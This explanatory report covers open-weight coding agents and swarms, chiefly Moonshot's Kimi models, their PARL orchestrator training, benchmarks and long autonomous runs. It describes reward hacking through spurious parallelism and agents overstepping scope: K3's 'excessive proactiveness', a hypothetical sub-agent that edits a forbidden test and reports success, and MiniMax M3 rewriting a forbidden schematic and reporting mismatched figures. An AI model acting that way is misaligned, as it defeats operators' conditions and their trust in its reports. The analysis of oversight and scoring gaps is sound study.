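# Open-weight coding agents and the risks of swarms that run for many hours

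## What are open-weight coding agents and swarms?

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software in many small steps, with little or no help from a person. It consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, which carries out the actions specified in that text. An agent is open-weight if anyone can download its model. A swarm is many agents working at the same time on one goal.

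Open-weight coding agents and swarms have both grown quickly. In November 2025, Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that publishes its Kimi models for download, claimed that Kimi K2 Thinking could take 200 to 300 actions in a row without human help, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. In April 2026, Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K2.6* a run of more than 4,000 actions over twelve hours and swarms of up to 300 agents. These are all the developer's own figures.

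### One task, one agent

One small example is a demonstration by the AI company PrismML, in which a test in a software project had begun to fail after an upgrade. (A test is a short program that checks whether a piece of code does what it should.) The test passed when run alone but failed when run alongside the others. According to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026), PrismML's 5.9-gigabyte model can work offline to trace such a bug, write a patch and test it in 180 actions.

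Simplified, a run of this kind goes as follows.

1. The program around the model, known as the harness, sends a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the request: find out why this test fails since the upgrade, and repair the code without changing the test.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it. Here the call is to run all the tests. The model cannot run anything, so the harness does it.
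3. The harness adds the result, an error message, to the record of the session and sends the record back to the model.
4. The model chooses again. It runs the failing test alone, and the test passes, which suggests that some other test leaves a changed setting behind. It opens files, writes a tiny program that reproduces the fault, changes two lines of code and reruns the tests. Each of these actions is another turn of the loop.
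5. After many turns the record nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at one time. The harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the loop goes on.
6. The tests pass. The model submits the repair, and the harness ends the run.

The tools can be very simple. Moonshot AI gave K2.6 six tools for its software repair tests: one to run commands, one to view a file, one to create a file, two to edit text, and one to submit the finished work. No step in the loop requires a person, and the model determines when the job is done. A run can therefore last minutes or days, ending when the model stops, the harness reaches a limit, or somebody intervenes.

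Step 3 adds a cost because the model keeps no memory between turns, so the harness has to supply the whole record every time. Franzen (2026) points out in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* that an agent may therefore reread far more old text than new. Long runs are affordable largely because developers charge less for text that their computers have already processed and stored. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists a price of $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million of stored input (a token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one). If the record averages 100,000 tokens over 180 turns, the input totals 18 million tokens, which would cost $54 at the full price. If nine tenths of it is stored, which is roughly the rate Moonshot reports for coding, the cost falls to about $10.

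The summary in step 5 leaves things out, and how much this matters depends on the task. On a test of difficult web searches, K3 scored 91.2 when the harness condensed the record at 300,000 tokens and 90.4 when the model had its full window of a million tokens without condensing, so the summary did no harm there. But a repair job, unlike a search question with one short answer, comes with conditions, such as leaving the test as it is. If the summary omits that condition, the model has no other record of it unless the harness sends the original request again. Harnesses differ in such details, and models can be sensitive to them. Moonshot warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if the harness fails to pass back all of the model's earlier reasoning.

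### The same task, three sub-agents

The job could also go to an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, starts other agents to do the parts, and combines their results. In this example, it starts three sub-agents, each with its own loop and context window. The first runs the failing test with each of the other tests in turn to find the one that triggers the fault. The second reads the upgrade notes and lists the changes that affect this project. The third searches the code for settings that several tests share.

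Each sub-agent sends back a few lines. One has found that the fault appears only after the login test, another that the new version no longer clears stored settings between tests, and the third that three files read a stored setting. The orchestrator combines these findings and fixes the fault or starts a fourth agent to fix it.

This saves time and space in the orchestrator's context window, which holds three short reports instead of thousands of lines of test output. But the orchestrator has only the reports to work from, so if a sub-agent misreads the upgrade notes, its error looks like any other finding. The repair also can't begin until the agents find the cause, so the last part of the job goes no faster than with one agent.

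In Moonshot's swarms, the model decides how to divide the work during the run, a skill it learns in training. (Other swarms have no orchestrator, only agents that exchange messages.) Moonshot AI describes K2.6 swarms of 300 sub-agents working across 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* reports 4,000 steps for each sub-agent, which would come to 1.2 million. Moonshot's wording fits a shared total better, and on that reading each sub-agent takes an average of about 13 steps. A full-sized swarm would then carry out many short tasks rather than 300 long programming jobs. One of Moonshot's examples fits this pattern, with 100 sub-agents matching one person's CV to 100 jobs in California and producing a tailored version for each.

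### Open weights, open source and closed models

People who download an open-weight model get files containing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that "open source" means instead that the source code is public, and that a model can be both open-weight and open-source. Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and parts of the software for running the model and its agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

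Open weights can also come with conditions. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* describes two for Moonshot's latest model. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Everyone else may use, modify and redistribute it.

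A closed model is available only through services that its developer controls or authorises. The best-known models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are closed. A single country, or even a single company, can produce both open and closed models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max among that month's closed releases, while PrismML built its small downloadable model on an earlier Qwen.

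Someone who is allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network, in K3's case 16 of 896 specialised blocks. This reduces the computation, but the machine must still keep all the blocks ready to use. Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, a setup suited to a company or a well-funded laboratory. PrismML's 5.9-gigabyte model, by contrast, would fit on an ordinary laptop.

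### Three ways to use an open-weight model

The simplest way to use an open-weight model is through the developer's own service. Moonshot offers K3 through its website, its apps, its coding tool Kimi Code and an API, a connection through which other programs send requests. Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse it, close the account or change the model. For example, DeepSeek (2026), a developer in Hangzhou, announced that from 14 September 2026 it would answer all requests for its V4-Pro model with the newer V4.1-Flash. A developer cannot replace a downloaded copy in this way.

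Another company can also host the model. NVIDIA, the chip maker, has offered K3 since 20 August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* (2026). Requests then go to the host, which can block or cut off a customer, and the developer can't see them directly. Some hosts run a model less accurately than others, and Moonshot publishes a tool that helps customers find accurate ones. A host may not keep customers' prompts and outputs. Amazon stores neither when customers use its open-weight model Ergo on its Bedrock cloud service, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026).

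The remaining way is to run the model on one's own machines. This takes little skill for anyone who has the hardware. Moonshot AI's instructions for K2.6 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, amount to installing one program and typing one command. No outside company then handles the requests. Mediasat notes that whoever runs Ergo privately is responsible for their own security and data protection. Once the files circulate widely, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as The Indian Express observed of Moonshot's October release. Users can also remove the safeguards.

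Four parties take part in these arrangements:

- The *model developer* trains the model and publishes the weights.
- The *host* runs the model on its computers.
- The *framework maker* writes the harness.
- The *operator* deploys the agent and gives it access to tools and accounts.

One company may fill several of these roles. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon developed Ergo, hosts it on Bedrock and makes Kiro, a programming tool in which Ergo can work, though customers may also download the weights. The four roles may also belong to separate parties. A shop owner could run a Moonshot model on a rented NVIDIA service inside OpenClaw, a harness that keeps an agent working around the clock across a person's applications. If that agent deletes the wrong files, it is not obvious which of the four parties could have prevented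 it.

### The main releases

Moonshot met both deadlines it set for releasing model weights in the second half of 2026. It announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July, the day of its deadline. It announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre reports that they were released on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on Hugging Face.

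Mistral, a French company, also released the weights of its Large 4 in the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. DeepSeek updated its September model on 17 October, and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* describes the update as minor. The largest new model since K3.1 Pro is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) introduced on 1 December. The table starts with K2.5, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January.

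| Model | Developer | Release | Details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | Swarms of up to 100 sub-agents | SiliconANGLE; Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April 2026 | Swarms of up to 300 sub-agents | Moonshot AI |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Announced 16 July, weights 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion weights | Moonshot AI; Willison |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion weights | DeepSeek |
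| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Second half of 2026 | Successor to GLM-5.2 | Amazon |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Announced 24 October, weights 4 November 2026 | Same size as K3, more training on long agent tasks | TechNode; Metro Libre |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Early November 2026 | Finance among its main intended uses | PYMNTS |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion weights | Amazon; Mediasat |

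How close these models come to the closed ones depends on the test. On DeepSWE, a public test of software work, Amazon measured 77.9 for K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Ergo, both ahead of the closed Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Amazon's private software tasks, which it had kept out of Ergo's training, the closed models led, with 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for Astra, against 65.4 for Ergo and 58.6 for K3.1 Pro. Amazon is not a neutral judge of either group, because it chose and ran the private tasks and, as TecAdmin notes, its Bedrock service also offers Anthropic's models. Even so, Ergo trailed the closed models by at least 15 points on the private tasks, which is a reason not to infer parity from the public scores alone.

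### Three questions to keep apart

Test scores are evidence of whether agents can do the work, which in the example above means fixing the fault so that the failing test passes.

An agent could go beyond its instructions, for example by switching off the login test or replacing a second piece of software that nobody had mentioned, and still deliver a project in which every remaining test passes. Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a small obstacle or an unclear request. The company attributes this to training that emphasised long and difficult tasks, though the same training makes the model useful for long runs. It advises operators to write tighter limits into the instructions.

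Whether anyone can notice and stop an agent that has gone beyond its task depends less on the model than on how it is hosted and monitored. On Moonshot's own service, the developer could in principle see the requests and cut them off. On private machines, only the operator can do this, and an operator who starts a run in the evening may not check it until morning.

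## How does a model learn to direct many sub-agents?

Any model can start sub-agents if its harness offers a tool for doing so. Directing them well is harder, because the model has to judge which parts of a job are independent, how many sub-agents to start and what instructions to give each one. Programmers can hard-code those decisions in the harness. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* traces the company's swarm to an employee who was doing this in June 2025 to automate a daily search for stock-market news. At her hundredth line of if-else rules, she realised she was writing a multi-agent system.

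Moonshot instead trained the model to make these decisions. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists K2.5 as the only industrial system it reviewed whose developer openly describes training an orchestrator this way. It adds that Moonshot published too little about its data and settings for others to repeat the training, so what follows is the company's own account.

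### Only the orchestrator learns

The orchestrator has the usual tools for searching, browsing and running code. It also has one tool that creates a sub-agent with a name and standing instructions, and another that sends a sub-agent a task. It can send many tasks at once, and each sub-agent returns a single message when it finishes its task.

During PARL, the sub-agents are frozen, meaning they run on earlier versions of the model whose weights no longer change. Training treats their messages like web pages or error messages, as input the orchestrator reads and responds to. Moonshot first used small models as sub-agents for efficiency, then moved to larger ones.

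Freezing the sub-agents helps with what researchers call the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which agents' work led to a good or bad result. Suppose an orchestrator asks three sub-agents when a company was founded. Two return the wrong year, one returns the right year, and the orchestrator picks the right one. If training rewarded all four agents for the correct final answer, it would reinforce two bad searches. It would also penalize a sub-agent that had done its part well whenever the final answer was wrong. Freezing also makes training more stable, since the orchestrator no longer has to direct sub-agents whose behavior keeps changing.

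Moonshot AI overstates the case when it claims that, once the sub-agents are frozen, all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's decisions. A frozen sub-agent can still misread a page and fail a sensible assignment, which lowers the orchestrator's score. But over many attempts such errors should roughly average out, and they can't teach the frozen sub-agents bad habits.

Freezing the sub-agents also has drawbacks. They learn nothing from PARL about working in a team, such as how to report a doubt so that the orchestrator can act on it, and the orchestrator practises only with copies of Moonshot's own models. With K2.6, Moonshot AI introduced a preview called Claw Groups, in which the model coordinates people and agents that may run any model and bring their own tools and memory. It is an open question how well a skill learned with frozen Kimi models carries over to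 such a mixed group.

### A reward in three parts

The score for each attempt, called the reward, is a sum:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it when sub-agents complete their tasks. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two bonuses count.

Moonshot worries that rewarding only the result could lead to what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything as a single agent. A model that has learned to work alone will probably delegate clumsily at first, and if its early attempts score no better than working alone, training won't reinforce delegation.

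K2.5's training makes several attempts at each problem and compares each reward with the average for that problem. As an invented example, four attempts at a hard problem all fail, so r_perf is 0 each time. Three attempts worked alone and earn 0. The fourth started sub-agents, all of which finished, so with both bonus weights at 0.1 it earns 0.2. The average is 0.05, so the fourth attempt is 0.15 above it and the others are 0.05 below. Training therefore makes delegation more likely, even though every attempt failed. Without the bonuses, all four rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the comparison.

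A model that gets a bonus for starting sub-agents can exploit it by starting many with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. It is a case of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing the work the score was meant to measure. The r_finish term partly counters this by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents complete, but an orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out fifty trivial subtasks that all get finished.

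This is one good reason to reduce λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, as Moonshot does. The bonuses get the model to try delegation. Without them, starting a sub-agent increases the reward only if it improves the result or helps the orchestrator finish within its limits. According to *Kimi K2.5*, both accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose gradually during training. Moonshot did not publish a comparison run without the bonuses, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed.

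The choice of training tasks also matters. Moonshot wrote prompts for tasks that a single agent would struggle to complete within its step limit, such as searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. None of the prompts told the model to work in parallel.

### Counting the longest branch

The allowance itself encourages delegation, because Moonshot counts steps in an unusual way. It divides a run into stages. In each stage the main agent either uses a tool itself or launches a group of sub-agents, and the stage lasts as long as the slowest sub-agent in the group. The number of critical steps is the sum over all stages:

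critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + steps of the longest-running sub-agent)

For example, an orchestrator might use one step to search, one step to launch three sub-agents that take 20, 35 and 50 steps, and one step to write the answer. This run has 1 + (1 + 50) + 1 = 53 critical steps, while the agents take 108 steps in total.

If the orchestrator splits the 50-step task into two 25-step tasks, the longest branch is now 35 steps, and the count falls to 1 + (1 + 35) + 1 = 38. The sub-agents still do 105 steps of work in total. With a limit of 60 critical steps, either version of the swarm would finish in time, but a single agent doing the same work would not. The limit therefore still favors parallel work after the bonuses have fallen to zero.

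But critical steps limit only delay. If the second version had another 100 sub-agents, each taking 35 steps, the critical-step count would stay at 38 while the total rose from 108 to 3,608. Moonshot points out that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure if they don't shorten the longest branch, but they carry no penalty under it either. Whoever runs the swarm still pays for all 3,608 steps, and anyone checking the work would have to look through all of them. Moonshot tells customers that a swarm task uses several times the credits of an ordinary agent task.

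K2.5's wider training does include a separate reward for using fewer tokens. Moonshot doesn't explain whether this reward counts sub-agents' tokens, and the PARL formula has no term for them.

A designer can penalize total activity directly. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained an orchestrator of only four billion weights, mainly on mathematics problems. Like PARL's, their reward includes a bonus for making calls in parallel. It also includes a bonus for economy, half for keeping the text short and half for keeping the total price of the tool calls low. Each half starts to shrink when the run exceeds a target and falls to zero at twice the target. Their system is much smaller than Moonshot's, with at most four parallel calls in each of twelve rounds, so it doesn't show that the same penalty would work for hundreds of sub-agents.

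### Separate contexts

Besides speeding up work, sub-agents save space in the orchestrator's context window because each has its own. Moonshot calls this context sharding. A swarm can spread the material over many windows from the start, instead of shortening the record once a single window is full.

In an example from *Kimi K2.5*, a user supplied 24 hours of video from the game *Black Myth: Wukong*, in 32 files totalling 40 gigabytes, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator started 32 sub-agents, one per file. Each extracted still images, studied them and saved its findings. The orchestrator then read the findings, started nine more sub-agents to make short clips, and built the page.

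Moonshot presents PARL as a way for the model to learn when to work in parallel. The video example is weak evidence for that, because the model's written reasoning mentions an instruction file that told it to use parallel sub-agents for any video of 25 megabytes or more. The example does show the model carrying out a large division of labour when instructed to.

### What the swarm added

Moonshot tested the K2.5 swarm on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In WideSearch, the agent compiles long lists of facts and loses points for missing or wrong items. Moonshot's in-house test covers open-ended web searches, mass downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. The table also includes the one comparison Moonshot published for K2.6.

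| Model and test | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2.5, BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 | *Kimi K2.5* |
| K2.5, WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 | *Kimi K2.5* |
| K2.5, in-house test | 41.6 | – | 58.3 | *Kimi K2.5* |
| K2.6, BrowseComp | – | 83.2 | 86.3 | Moonshot AI |

Most of the jump from 60.6 to 78.4 has little to do with delegation. In the plain single-agent test, K2.5 failed any question that overflowed its context window. When the harness discarded the history and let the agent continue, the score rose to 74.9. The swarm added 3.5 points to that, and the corresponding gain for K2.6 was 3.1 points. The K2.5 figures on BrowseComp also come from a single run, which is weak evidence for a 3.5-point gap.

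The WideSearch result is somewhat more reliable because Moonshot averaged four runs. The largest gain, 16.7 points, came on the in-house test, where the swarm did well, as expected, because Moonshot designed the tasks to reward splitting the work. Moonshot also reports a rise on BrowseComp from 15.9% for a single agent to 33.3% for the swarm, but these scores are far below those in the technical report, and Moonshot doesn't explain the difference.

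The time savings are clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew with the target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's running time increased from about 1.8 to over 7 units, while the swarm's increased from about 0.6 to 1.6. Moonshot repeats the 4.5-times figure for K2.6 on its help pages without a new measurement.

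Improving the model can also help more than using a swarm. As a single agent with context management, K2.6 scored 80.8 on WideSearch and 83.2 on BrowseComp, higher than the K2.5 swarm on both.

All of these are search and document tasks, which divide naturally into independent pieces. Moonshot lists code review and changes across many files among the uses of its swarm, but these results don't measure either. In software, one agent's change can break another's.

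### What "300 sub-agents, 4,000 steps" means

K2.6's 4,000 steps may be a total shared by all 300 sub-agents, which would give each about 13 on average. The Decoder read the figure as 4,000 apiece, but Moonshot AI's other descriptions suggest a shared total. The company gives the K2.6 figure as more than 4,000 tool calls "in a single task", of which the main agent oversees 15 steps. AlternativeTo's *Chinese AI model Kimi k2.5 launches with parallel agent swarm* also treats the K2.5 figure as a total, of 1,500 tool calls per job. A later help page, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, keeps both numbers for the K3 version.

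Some sub-agents may take many more steps than the average of 13. In the BrowseComp test of K2.5, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps, so 40 sub-agents could use all 4,000. An operator might therefore see a few dozen fairly long investigations or hundreds of short tasks. These figures describe capacity, and the survey of orchestrator training treats them as evidence of what Moonshot deploys, not as evidence that anyone could reproduce the training behind them.

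Moonshot has published no scores by number of sub-agents, so its results don't show whether a swarm of 300 is much better than a swarm of ten. The newsletter Understanding AI has collected some evidence from closed models. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found the largest improvement between one agent and ten. A group of 100 did far better than groups of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

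Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much swarms gain from extra agents, using a measure that economists apply to human teams. A value of 1 means that extra workers never get in each other's way, and lower values mean diminishing returns. He puts swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol between 0.5 and 0.7. In the standard economic model, useful work grows as the number of agents raised to that power, so 300 agents would do the work of roughly 17 to 54 that never overlapped. Nobody has shown that the estimate holds for Kimi models, whose orchestrator was trained differently, but it is a reason not to assume that 300 sub-agents do 300 times the work of one.

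### Teaching a small model to delegate

This skill apparently doesn't require a giant model. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory model with 35 billion weights, about one eightieth as many as Kimi K3. The laboratory intends the model to run on local machines, including some ordinary workstations.

The Shanghai team taught Sage to delegate mainly by having it imitate a teacher model. The teacher worked through research tasks and decided for itself when to start sub-agents. The team recorded these runs and turned each agent's part into a separate training example, so that Sage could learn to act as both orchestrator and sub-agent. Sage then attempted tasks itself in both roles, while training moved its choice of each next token closer to the teacher's. Moonshot gets around the credit assignment problem by stopping the sub-agents from learning. The Shanghai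 team instead lets them learn from detailed feedback on their own work rather than from a shared final score.

The team also distinguishes between two ways of dividing a job. An orchestrator can give several sub-agents rival approaches to the same question, in which case one good answer may be enough. Or it can give them different parts of one product, all of which have to work. If each of three sub-agents succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least one succeeds in 99% of cases and all three in only 51%. (Copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes, so the first figure is optimistic.)

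Each Sage sub-agent has to return its result along with its evidence, an assessment of its own work and a list of open issues. This report can correct the orchestrator's mistakes. In one demonstration, which the developers selected, the model researched the owners of the 50 most-viewed YouTube channels. The orchestrator had told a sub-agent that Sony operated the StarPlus channel, but the sub-agent found evidence that it belonged to Disney Star, now JioStar. The orchestrator used the correction in its own report.

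Delegation raised Sage's score on BrowseComp from 81.7 to 82.8, an even smaller gain than Moonshot's. It raised Sage's score on DeepResearch Bench II, a test of report writing, from 43.7 to 47.5. Sage's single-agent baseline could also discard its history and start again up to five times. So a small model can learn to run a swarm, but it gains only modestly on these tests.

### Training agents beside their peers

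OpenAI, whose best-known models are closed, seems to have taken a different route. Understanding AI reports, from interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that the company now sometimes trains its models in environments with other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to reach objectives together. Brown explained that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their work. He called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train" and attributed the eventual success mainly to more general and powerful models.

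That account is second-hand. Brown didn't explain how OpenAI scores such training or how it divides credit among agents that are all learning, so we can't compare its method directly with PARL.

Kimi's swarms are still structured differently from OpenAI's. In PARL, a sub-agent receives a task and sends one message back to the orchestrator. It gets no practice in persuading other sub-agents, asking them for help or forming a team. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the work and creates the sub-agents. OpenAI's agents don't need an orchestrator. In their July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of them formed teams and divided the work without anyone telling them to. The shared name "swarm" is not a good reason to expect the same from Kimi's sub-agents.

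It would be equally rash to rule it out, because anyone who writes a harness can add a message board to an open-weight model. *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system, has one, and its harness controls which sub-agents may use it. OpenAI's own product looks more like Moonshot's than Brown's account suggests. *Multi-agent*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes a root agent that starts the sub-agents and combines their answers.

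### Permission and scope

The PARL reward has three terms, which score whether the orchestrator starts sub-agents, whether the sub-agents finish and whether the result is good. By the end of training only the result counts, and none of the terms concerns what the agents are allowed to do.

In the earlier software repair example, the operator wants a failing test to pass and forbids any change to the test. Suppose the orchestrator asks a sub-agent to make the test pass but forgets to mention this condition, and the sub-agent edits the test and reports success. If the scoring program only checks that the test passes, this run gets the same reward as a repair that leaves the test unchanged. The bonus for finished subtasks could make the problem slightly worse early in training. If a subtask counts as unfinished when the sub-agent stops to ask for permission, the orchestrator gets more reward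 by writing assignments that never prompt such questions.

Better scoring catches some of this. *Sage-A1.5* grades software repairs with hidden tests added only after the agent has finished, so an agent gains nothing by changing the tests it can see. But hidden tests can't detect changes to software they don't cover. For open-ended tasks, Moonshot uses other models as graders, and their criteria include strict instruction following. These graders could penalise a breach of the operator's conditions if they notice it.

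One could object, with good reason, that permission is the harness's job and the reward needn't deal with it. While Sage attempts software tasks, its developers block all access to the internet, and the block works however the model was trained. In *ArcticSwarm*, the harness resets each sub-agent's tools with every assignment and withholds the tool for submitting a report until the work has passed certain checks.

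Other systems leave more to the orchestrator. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator chooses each sub-agent's instructions, background information, tools and model, and the sub-agent can use only the tools it receives. However, the orchestrator sets this limit, and its own success depends on getting the job done. In OpenAI's product, sub-agents share the tools available to the root agent. Moonshot's tool for creating a sub-agent has no setting for permissions. The orchestrator is instead told to describe the sub-agent's "role, capabilities, and boundaries" in the sub-agent's standing instructions, so these boundaries exist only as text.

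The harness also can't enforce every limit. It can keep an agent off the internet or out of a folder, but a sub-agent that repairs code needs to edit files, and whether an edit falls within the task often depends on what the operator meant. The orchestrator has to pass such limits on, and the sub-agent has to respect them. A developer could train for this by including tasks in which breaking a limit is the easiest way to succeed, and scoring whether the agents break it. The tasks that Moonshot describes for PARL are mostly searches, downloads and document analysis, where an agent can seldom damage anything belonging to the operator.

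## What do runs of many hours show?

Moonshot describes five long engineering runs in its launch announcements for K2.6 and K3.

| Run | Model | Duration | Tool calls | Reported result | How Moonshot checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference program in Zig | K2.6 | Over 12 hours | Over 4,000 | From about 15 to 193 tokens per second | Speed test |
| exchange-core | K2.6 | 13 hours | Over 1,000 | From 0.43 to 1.24 million transactions per second | Speed test |
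| Operations agent | K2.6 | 5 days | Not given | Handled alerts through to resolution | Published worklog |
| GPU kernels | K3 | Up to 24 hours | Not given | Close to Claude Fable 5 | Speed tests with a tolerance for numerical error |
| Chip design | K3 | 48 hours | Not given | Over 8,700 tokens per second | Design software and simulation |

### Five demonstrations

In the Zig run, K2.6 downloaded a small Qwen model onto a Mac and wrote a program in Zig to run it. Few people use this programming language, so K2.6 had probably seen little of it in training. According to Moonshot AI, K2.6 went through 14 rounds of improvement and made a tool call about every 11 seconds. The starting speed of 15 tokens per second presumably came from K2.6's own first draft, in which case the thirteenfold gain partly reflects a slow start. A better comparison is that the final version was about 20% faster than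 LM Studio, an existing program for running models on one's own computer.

In the second coding run, K2.6 worked on exchange-core, an eight-year-old open-source program that matches buy and sell orders for a financial exchange. K2.6 tried 12 ways of speeding it up and changed more than 4,000 lines. It studied charts of where the program spent its time, then cut the number of threads (parts of a program that run side by side) from six to three. Moonshot reports that the program's speed nearly tripled, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the program as already near its limits. One possible explanation is that the old thread settings suited the test machine badly. Moonshot doesn't say whether the faster program still matches every order correctly.

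The five-day run is the longest and the least informative. Moonshot's reinforcement learning infrastructure team had a K2.6 agent monitor its systems, respond to incidents and carry out routine operations. The company published an anonymised worklog but no success rate. Such an agent spends much of its time waiting for something to go wrong, so a five-day run may include only a few hours of work.

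The kernel test of K3 is closer to an experiment. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, and a faster kernel makes the whole model cheaper to run. Moonshot AI gave each model an identical isolated computer and up to 24 hours to speed up four kernels on two makes of chip. K3 came close to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all three of which are closed models. Moonshot says that most of the models gained some speed by computing slightly less precisely, within the limits it allowed. It also says that an early version of K3 did most of the K3 team's kernel work late in the model's development.

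K3 also designed a chip to run a tiny language model built on K3's own architecture. In 48 hours it wrote the design, improved it and verified it with open-source design software. The design fits 1.46 million standard cells, the ready-made blocks of a digital circuit, into four square millimetres and meets its timing requirements at 100 megahertz. In simulation, the chip reached 8,700 tokens per second. Moonshot calls this an early proof of concept and reports no measurements from a manufactured chip.

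### What the accounts leave out

All five are success stories chosen by the company that sells the model. In the announcements, Moonshot doesn't say how often it tried each task, how many runs failed, or how much work people put into the instructions and tools beforehand. If a model finishes such jobs one time in ten, a company that tries 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to publish.

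Moonshot describes the chip design as a single autonomous run. That rules out human help during the 48 hours, but the team may have learned from earlier attempts which instructions to give.

*Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) reports a similar job more carefully. Its agents, all running on the closed model Claude Opus 5.5, spent 186 hours and about $3,000 speeding up a kernel for Kimi Delta Attention, a component of K3's architecture. The paper calls this a case study because there was only one run. It also notes that the agents began by adapting an existing fast kernel, so the result measures improvement over code that was already fast.

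No one outside Moonshot AI seems to have repeated any of its five runs so far. Open weights make this possible, since anyone with the hardware can rerun the Zig task on exactly the same model, even years later. Moonshot has also published the chip design and a compiler for graphics chips that K3 wrote, and labels both as demonstrations. Outsiders can test that code, but they can't tell from it how many attempts came before it.

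The closest outside evidence on chip design comes from *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), which reports how two open-weight models did on six analog circuit tasks. K3 passed five, including repairing a circuit's physical layout and designing an amplifier from a specification, and a separate grader confirmed the results. It failed the sixth, which was diagnosing a faulty voltage regulator from its symptoms. MiniMax M3 passed only two. In one task it rewrote a schematic, which the rules forbade, and in another it reported figures that didn't match the grader's measurements.

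Designing analog circuits is different from designing a digital chip, so these results don't confirm K3's 48-hour run. They do make it more believable, because K3 did well in a related field on tasks that someone else set and graded.

### Running time and time horizon

K2.6's Zig run lasted 12 hours, but Moonshot doesn't estimate how long the same job would take a person. It could be three hours or three weeks, so the run doesn't show that K2.6 can do tasks that take people 12 hours. Running time also depends on the machine, because the model would take longer to do the same work on a slower host.

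K3, by contrast, reproduced a set of known relations from computational astrophysics in about two hours, checking more than 20 papers and writing over 3,000 lines of code. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks.

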